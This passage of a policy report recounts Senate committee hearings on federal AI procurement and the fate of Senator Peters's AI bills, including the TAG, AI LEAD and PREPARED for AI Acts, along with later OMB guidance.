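Rayid Ghani, a professor of machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that many harms begin before an agency chooses a product. He said agencies often set out to buy AI without defining the problem, checking that AI was the right tool or consulting the people it would affect. Designing a system involves hundreds of choices about what matters, such as whether to save money or help more people, and the vendor makes any that the agency doesn't.

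Ghani had seen this with systems meant to identify police officers likely to use unjustified force. The departments' purchasing documents asked whether the software would stay online and whether people could log in. They did not ask whether it would reduce police shootings. He made four recommendations:

- Buy AI for specific uses rather than as a general-purpose product.
- Write common requirements and templates that agencies can start from.
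- Involve the affected communities from the beginning and throughout.
- Give purchasing staff training, tools and ways of working together.

Peters asked whether one set of requirements could work across government. Ghani thought that about 80 per cent of the requirements could be standard. Every agency could ask how a vendor had built and tested its system, and which people the system worked for and which it failed. The remaining 20 per cent, including the goals and the trade-offs between them, would depend on the service. He wanted audits of the goals, the technology, how employees used its advice, and the eventual results.

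Devaki Raj, a co-founder of the start-up CrowdAI, explained why a vendor's figures could mislead a buyer. Her company had built a model to find remote airstrips used by drug traffickers in South America. It found all of them, but it also flagged so many dirt roads that analysts had little use for it. Another model mapped wildfires well in the forests of northern California but needed retraining when fires moved to urban areas in the south. She wanted agencies to have their own test data ready before choosing a vendor and to fund continued retraining in their contracts.

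Roberts said his team had involved ethics specialists, testers and the eventual users from the start of planning. He said agencies could make responsible use a factor in awarding a contract and a condition of performing it successfully. He admitted that officials often concentrated on whether a tool worked and neglected the safeguards once they had signed the contract. He wanted everyone entering the purchasing workforce to be trained in AI, and civilian agencies to have the Pentagon's more flexible contracting powers.

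Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who created ImageNet, an influential collection of labelled images, wanted vendors to disclose how they gathered their data and what risks they had found. She also argued that purchasing rules were not enough. Only a few companies could afford to train the largest models, so she asked Congress to fund computing power and data for public researchers. Without that funding, she said, the government would lack the experts it needed to buy or regulate AI well.

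James Lankford challenged the panel to define "responsible use" of AI. After a long pause, Raj suggested that everyone should benefit equally, while Li said the meaning would depend on the use. Lankford's question was a fair test of the purchasing approach, because a company cannot comply with a contract term nobody has defined. Later in the hearing, Ghani gave Peters a more useful answer, which was that agencies could agree on what evidence to demand without agreeing on a single definition.

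Lankford also opposed Peters's plan for an AI officer in each agency. He compared it to appointing a screwdriver representative, who would look for more ways to use screwdrivers. He preferred to have AI specialists among the existing technology staff.

### Hassan's questions

Hassan told Li she was concerned about public safety and national security, and asked how purchasing policy could guard against AI behaving unpredictably. Li replied that agencies should consider privacy, bias and trustworthiness at every stage. This was sensible advice for a buyer but hardly addressed the risk of unpredictable behavior.

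She put her other three questions to Roberts. She asked whether the government could have one body check AI products for all agencies, as it already did for cloud computing services through FedRAMP, a programme she and Peters had worked to put into law. Roberts thought this would help. She then asked whether old computer systems would hold back AI, and whether an existing federal AI centre could support smaller agencies. He called the centre good, but only a "pocket" of expertise.

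Five days later, at her own hearing, Hassan returned to unpredictable AI but proposed much stronger measures, including hardware that would run only safe systems. The proposals differ partly in scope, since a FedRAMP for AI could keep an unsafe product out of federal offices but could not stop a terrorist from using the same product to plan an attack.

### Paul's objection

Rand Paul thought his colleagues had overlooked the most dangerous user of AI, the government. At the May hearing, he warned that agencies were using public money to monitor and censor Americans' speech, and that AI would make this easier to do and harder to detect, according to the Kentucky radio station WUKY (2023). He told the writer Jacob Siegel that the government could not define domestic disinformation without violating the First Amendment. Siegel agreed that there should be limits on the government's use of AI,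 according to Paul's office.

In September Paul pointed to Civil Sanctuary, a 2021 Pentagon programme that aimed to help social media platforms moderate more content with AI. He also cited a recent appeals court ruling that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by pressing platforms to remove posts, including some about Covid-19. He feared that officials could use AI to search the whole internet for speech they disliked.

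Paul's witness was Michael Shellenberger, a journalist who had reported on Twitter's internal documents. He testified that AI already did most of the work of removing posts, while people decided what it should remove. In *AI For The People*, Shellenberger (2023) argued that internet users, rather than the government or large technology companies, should control the AI that filters what they see. He asked Congress for much stricter oversight of federal funding for such tools.

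Paul doubted that better contracts would solve this problem, though he did not oppose them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, had refused to give him unclassified documents. He asked how Congress could control an agency's contracts without knowing its budget.

Peters did not answer him directly. After the opening statements, he asked Roberts about managing risk. Li later agreed that federal AI should respect the Bill of Rights, and all five witnesses, including Shellenberger, supported a legal duty to tell people when they were dealing with AI. Such a duty would help someone who had been refused benefits more than someone whose post had disappeared after an agency spoke privately with a platform.

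The Supreme Court overturned the appeals court's ruling in June 2024 because the people suing lacked standing, the right to bring the case. That made Paul's strongest evidence much weaker but did not refute it, because the Court did not decide whether officials had broken the law. His point about contracts still holds. Purchasing rules can make a vendor prove that its product works, but that would not rule out a surveillance tool that works very well. Ghani's audit of goals could catch the problem if someone independent of the agency carried it out.

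### November 2023: the philosophy of AI

The fourth hearing, on 8 November, was about what history and philosophy could teach lawmakers about AI. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that new technology does not automatically make workers better off. He said companies were directing AI towards replacing and monitoring workers, and he wanted government policy to encourage AI that helps workers do more valuable work.

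Margaret Hu, a law professor at William & Mary, was concerned that automated systems could weaken constitutional rights, and asked Congress to let constitutional principles guide AI regulation from the start. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, compared AI to a mirror because it learns from records of what people have done and so tends to repeat their past choices, including unjust ones. She urged Congress to keep people responsible for important decisions, and rejected the view that regulation is bad for innovation.

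The hearing probably had little effect on the committee's bills. Acemoglu was mostly concerned with private investment and employment, which lay largely outside the committee's jurisdiction. Hu's and Vallor's concerns overlapped with the protections for people's rights in Peters's later PREPARED for AI Act, but Venkatasubramanian and Eppink had already asked for such protections in more practical terms.

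### January 2024: rules or capacity

The last hearing, on 10 January 2024, was about using AI to improve public services. Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the civic technology group Code for America and had been a deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House, argued that agencies' ability to do the work mattered more than new rules. She said each layer of a bureaucracy tends to interpret instructions more rigidly than the layer above, so a reasonable safeguard can become a long procedure that discourages staff from trying anything. She wanted Congress to make hiring technical experts easier and remove procedures that got in their way.

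Earlier witnesses had given her argument some support. Ho had found that 88 per cent of agencies ignored an existing requirement to write AI plans, so another requirement might not achieve much. Roberts had said that the number of rules distracted purchasing staff from the people who would use the product. But Idaho's officials had plenty of freedom when they built their spreadsheet, and the families had to go to court to find out what was in it. Skilled staff might have avoided the errors, but they would not necessarily have disclosed the formulas.

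Peters's approach overlapped with Pahlka's, since he had already passed a law to train purchasing officials in AI and wanted to extend the training to managers. The harder question was whether the rules or the skilled staff should come first. Rules that take effect before agencies have enough skilled people could produce paperwork without protecting the public, but waiting for the staff would leave the public exposed in the meantime.

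The other two witnesses also focused on capacity. Beth Simone Noveck, who led New Jersey's work on government innovation, described the state's use of AI in public services and called for more training. Beth Blauer of Johns Hopkins University stressed that agencies needed good data before AI could help them.

### The hedge fund report

In June 2024 Peters's staff published a report on hedge funds' use of AI in trading. They gathered information from funds and examined how financial regulators were responding. The staff found that funds used different names and definitions for their AI systems and had no common standard for when a person should review a trading decision. Existing and proposed regulations did not classify the systems by risk. The staff recommended common definitions, minimum operating standards and internal risk assessments, and wanted regulators to clarify how existing rules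 applied to AI.

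## The bills on government AI and what became of them

Peters had worked on two laws about government AI before his hearings began. He introduced the AI Training Act with Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio, to teach federal employees, especially those who buy technology, about AI. Nextgov's *AI Workforce Training Bill Clears Senate* (2021) reported that the Senate passed the bill unanimously in December 2021, and it later became law. The Advancing American AI Act, which Peters led, became law in 2022. Among other things, it covers the inventories in which agencies list their uses of AI.

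In the 118th Congress the full committee approved four more of his bills on the subject. Each had a Republican co-sponsor, but none became law.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main duty | Committee vote | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Training Act (S. 1564) | Peters, Mike Braun | Train federal managers and supervisors in AI every year | Approved 17 May 2023 | Reported 2 November 2023, Report 118-109 |
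| TAG Act (S. 1865) | Peters, Braun, James Lankford | Tell people when AI helps decide their case, and let them appeal | 10–1, 14 June 2023 | Reported 22 August 2023, Report 118-89 |
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2293) | Peters, John Cornyn | Put a Chief AI Officer in every agency | 10–2, 26 July 2023 | Reported 10 September 2024, Report 118-216 |
| PREPARED for AI Act (S. 4495) | Peters, Thom Tillis | Check and control the risks of AI that agencies buy and use | 8–3, 31 July 2024 | Reported 16 December 2024, Report 118-291 |

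The Transparent Automated Governance (TAG) Act was the simplest of the three larger bills. The OMB would have had 270 days to write guidance, and agencies another 270 to carry it out. Anyone dealing with certain automated systems would have received a notice in plain language. If such a system contributed to an important decision against them, they could have appealed and had a person review it.

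The committee's report on the bill, *Transparent Automated Governance Act* (2023), gives examples of the harms that concerned its members. A facial recognition app that migrants had to use to apply for asylum at the Mexican border failed to register many people with darker skin. Algorithms in at least a dozen states wrongly took Medicaid help away from thousands of people with disabilities, and one state called its formula a trade secret, as Idaho had in the case Ritchie Eppink described to the committee. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to cost less than $500,000 because existing orders and memos already covered most of its requirements.

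### Buying a fraud detector

The PREPARED for AI Act was much longer. To see how the version the committee approved, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, would work, suppose that all the bill's deadlines have passed and an agency that pays benefits wants to buy software that flags claims for possible fraud.

The agency could not buy any AI until it had a Chief AI Officer and, if it was a larger agency, a board to oversee AI. The officer would then decide whether this use of the software was high risk. A use counted as high risk if the software's output was "a principal basis" for a decision with a serious effect on someone's rights, safety or access to important services.

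Software that rejected claims by itself would clearly have qualified. If it only chose which claims an employee should investigate, the agency could have argued that the employee's investigation was the real basis for the decision. The bill allowed an agency to treat one use as low risk even within a high-risk area. That is reasonable for a tool that sorts mail, but it would also have given agencies an easy way to avoid the safeguards for a tool that delays honest people's payments for months. The GAO would have checked every year for five years whether agencies classified their uses properly.

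If the officer decided that the software was high risk, the agency would have to examine specific dangers, such as those to privacy and civil rights, and explain its decision clearly enough for a reasonable person to follow. It would also need certain terms in the contract:

- The vendor would have to disclose what it had designed the software to do and what risks it knew of.
- The agency would keep its rights to the claims data, with protection against the vendor using the data without permission to improve its commercial products.
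- The vendor would have to keep non-public government data separate from all other data.
- Agency staff would have to hear about any "adverse outcome", such as the wrongful denial of a benefit, and receive an explanation of its cause.
- Testing would have to continue throughout the contract.

The data terms addressed much of what Lankford had asked at Hassan's hearing about who would own scans of vehicles at the border. They might also have prevented the kind of DHS contract Dewey Murdick had described at the same hearing.

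The vendor would also give the agency documents describing the types of data behind the software, how the vendor had measured performance and managed bias and safety risks, and the software's known limitations. The Chief AI Officer would decide whether these documents were good enough. The agency would have to keep them secure and could use them only to check the software's performance, its compliance with the law, and any harms or security problems. In a case like Idaho's, officials would have been better informed, but the bill did not entitle the families to a copy of the documents.

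Before using the software on real claims, the agency would test it in realistic conditions and estimate how often it might cause harm. Staff would learn when to ignore or overrule it. The agency would set rules for human involvement and for telling claimants about decisions, consult affected communities where appropriate, and finally determine whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

The bill required the agency to determine whether the benefits outweighed the risks, but did not clearly forbid it to go ahead if they didn't. In that case the agency "may decide to reevaluate" the use. It would have to give its determination to Congress or the OMB if they asked, so a bad decision could at least embarrass the agency.

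Once the software was running, the agency would have to monitor it, have a procedure for shutting it down and review its safeguards at least once a year. If the agency learned of new risks, it would have to decide whether to pause, stop or continue using the software.

The agency's head, or a designated deputy, could waive any pre-deployment requirement for up to a year. To do so, they would have to find in writing, after a person had assessed the risks, that the requirement would make people less safe, seriously obstruct critical work or harm national security. The agency would have 15 days to send the waiver to Congress and the OMB, which would check whether it was justified. If the software still did not comply after a year, the agency would have to stop using it.

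The public could find the software in the agency's inventory, with its risk level, a short explanation of the rating and the types of data used to train it. A claimant wrongly flagged by the software would still have needed the TAG Act to appeal, because the PREPARED bill contained no appeal process and only required agencies to have staff who could review and correct wrong decisions.

The bill's testing requirements would have started 18 months after it became law, but systems already in use would have had to meet them within 270 days. Taken literally, this timetable would have required an agency to test its old fraud detector nine months before it had to test a new one.

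### Banned uses and faster purchasing

The bill banned agencies outright from using AI in three ways. They could not use it to read people's emotions from their faces. They could not use it to infer traits such as race, religion or political opinions from biometric data and then act against someone, although they could estimate age when investigating child sexual abuse. They also could not use it to score people's trustworthiness from their social behaviour or personality in ways that might lead to discrimination. A fraud detector that searched claimants' social lives for signs of dishonesty could have fallen under this third ban.

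Two pilot programmes would have made purchasing faster. In one, an agency could describe a general need and pay several companies to try to meet it. The companies would have up to a year to show that their ideas could work and up to another year to test them on a small scale before the agency paid for a full version. Contracts could not exceed $25 million. The other programme covered research and prototypes, with a limit of $10 million per contract. Both would expire five years after the purchasing regulations changed to allow them. They would have given civilian agencies some of the contracting flexibility that William Roberts had requested.

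None of Jeff Alstott's proposals for regulating AI developers appears in the bill. It would have imposed duties on developers only through their dealings with agencies, so a company that never sold to the government could still have trained and released any model. The bill's definition of high risk includes "biological or chemical harms", but only for decisions an agency makes with AI. The provision closest to Alstott's idea of sharing safety problems would have required agencies and their suppliers to tell one another about adverse outcomes.

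### Chief AI Officers

Peters had first proposed the new officers in a separate bill, the *AI LEAD Act* (2024). Each agency would have 45 days to name one, and the larger agencies would have to choose a senior executive. The officers would sit on a council chaired by the OMB's director, and each of the larger agencies would have a board to coordinate its work on AI.

Rand Paul said at the July 2023 markup that this "seems like a good idea on the surface", but he opposed giving agencies new money for the posts, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. The committee rejected his amendment to end the law after two years. The version it sent to the Senate would have expired shortly after an OMB review due within five years. It also directed agencies to fill the posts with existing full-time employees where practicable, which should have kept the cost down.

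The PREPARED bill carried over the officers, the council and the boards. It dropped the seniority requirement and allowed an existing official, such as the chief information officer, to serve as the AI officer if they had expertise in AI. This was close to what Lankford had wanted. But an agency that had not filled the posts within 120 days would have had to stop developing or buying AI.

### The vote of 31 July 2024

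All seven Republicans on the committee opposed the PREPARED bill. Paul, Lankford and Rick Scott voted against it in person, while Mitt Romney, Ron Johnson, Josh Hawley and Roger Marshall opposed it with proxy votes, which did not count in the 8–3 tally. Hassan and the seven other majority senators voted for it. Thirteen months earlier, six of the seven Republicans had supported the TAG Act, and only Paul had opposed it.

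*Business Meeting on July 24, July 31, & September 18, 2024* (Kilbride, 2024), the clerk's record, lists seven amendments from Paul and two from Lankford that they did not offer. It records votes but not reasons, which have to be inferred from what the senators said elsewhere. Paul and Lankford had both criticised the plan for AI officers, which this bill included. The bill also required far more of agencies than the TAG Act did. A senator who distrusts the government can easily support a right to know about an automated decision and appeal it, but may see a long list of internal procedures as more bureaucracy.

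Romney's opposition is harder to explain, because three months before the vote he had proposed licensing the most powerful AI models. He may have thought the government's own software was much less dangerous. Hassan was the only member of the committee who both voted for the PREPARED bill and sponsored the December 2024 bill on extreme risks.

Cost was a weaker objection to the safeguards than to the rest of the bill. The Congressional Budget Office, in an estimate printed in the committee's report, *PREPARED for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), put the bill's total cost at $86 million over five years. The two purchasing programmes accounted for $77 million, assuming each awarded one new contract a year at the maximum price. The other $9 million was for writing policies and reports, and may leave out much of the work of testing individual systems.

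Peters had weakened the bill before the vote. The original text, *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024), covered independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the approved version left them out. The original also gave agencies a contractual right to suspend AI whose risks had become unacceptable. In the approved version, an agency "may consider" suspending it if the risks outweighed the benefits. Other changes focused the bill more narrowly on high-risk uses, added procedures to help small businesses compete and called for a report on how to speed up the use of very low-risk AI. The committee accepted the changes by unanimous consent, but they did not persuade any Republican member to support the bill.

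One part of the bill should have appealed to Paul, who had complained at the September 2023 hearing that DARPA would not show him unclassified documents. It would have let the committee request each agency's full inventory of AI uses, including a classified annex and any uses the agency considered too sensitive to publish. This would have made it harder for an agency to hide from Congress an AI tool for monitoring people's speech, though it would not have stopped the monitoring itself.

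Supporters argued that clear rules would help agencies use more AI and waste less money on it. Alexandra Reeve Givens, a witness at Peters's first hearing, said the bill would lead to "smarter and more informed procurement decisions". The committee's press release, *Committee Passes Peters and Tillis Bipartisan Bill to Ensure the Federal Government*, quotes both her and IBM, which said the government's purchasing power could "set the bar for adopting trustworthy AI". IBM's support suggests that a large vendor could accept the requirements, but not that a small company without staff to prepare the documents could. The approved bill called for a GAO study of how small companies fared.

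### No vote in the Senate

None of the four bills got past the Senate's calendar. The committee reported the PREPARED bill only 18 days before the Congress ended, which left it almost no chance. The TAG Act was ready for a vote for more than sixteen months, so lack of time cannot explain its failure. The committee approved the AI LEAD Act in July 2023 but did not report it until September 2024, and the delay hurt its chances.

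Two of the bills had companions in the House. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, sponsored a companion to the TAG Act and warned of "the authoritarian use of AI to control and restrict", according to Government Executive's *House lawmakers join push for agencies to disclose public-impacting AI uses* (2024). In June 2024, Democrat Gerry Connolly and Republican Andrew Garbarino introduced a companion to the AI LEAD Act.

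That bill has since reappeared as part of a larger one, an April 2026 House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The part is called "AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment", and its section headings follow those of the version Peters's committee approved, in the same order. Senator Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act of September 2025, which the Senate sent to the Judiciary Committee, is a different bill with the same short name.

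### The OMB's rules

Agencies got Chief AI Officers without the AI LEAD Act because OMB required them in its March 2024 guidance. Government Executive's *Senate bill mandating agency chief AI officers gets House companion* (2024) notes that the bill would have written several parts of that guidance into law.

In April 2025, under President Trump, the OMB replaced its guidance with two memos, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. They kept the officers, the boards in larger agencies and the public inventories. For uses they label high-impact, they require testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal. They also direct agencies to bar vendors from training commercial AI on non-public government data without consent. The agency buying the fraud detector would therefore have to do much of what the PREPARED bill would have required.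 It would also have to let claimants appeal, which the bill did not provide for.

The OMB can change these rules whenever an administration wants to, as it did about a year after issuing the first set, whereas changing a law would have required Congress. Agencies might still have ignored a law, however. Daniel Ho's evidence that most agencies had ignored an earlier requirement is a reason to doubt that either kind of rule works unless someone checks compliance.

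### The committee since 2025

Paul, who opposed at least three of Peters's four bills, became chairman of HSGAC in 2025, and the committee no longer has a Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight. Any new Senate version of the bills would probably go to HSGAC, where the chairman decides which bills come up for a markup.
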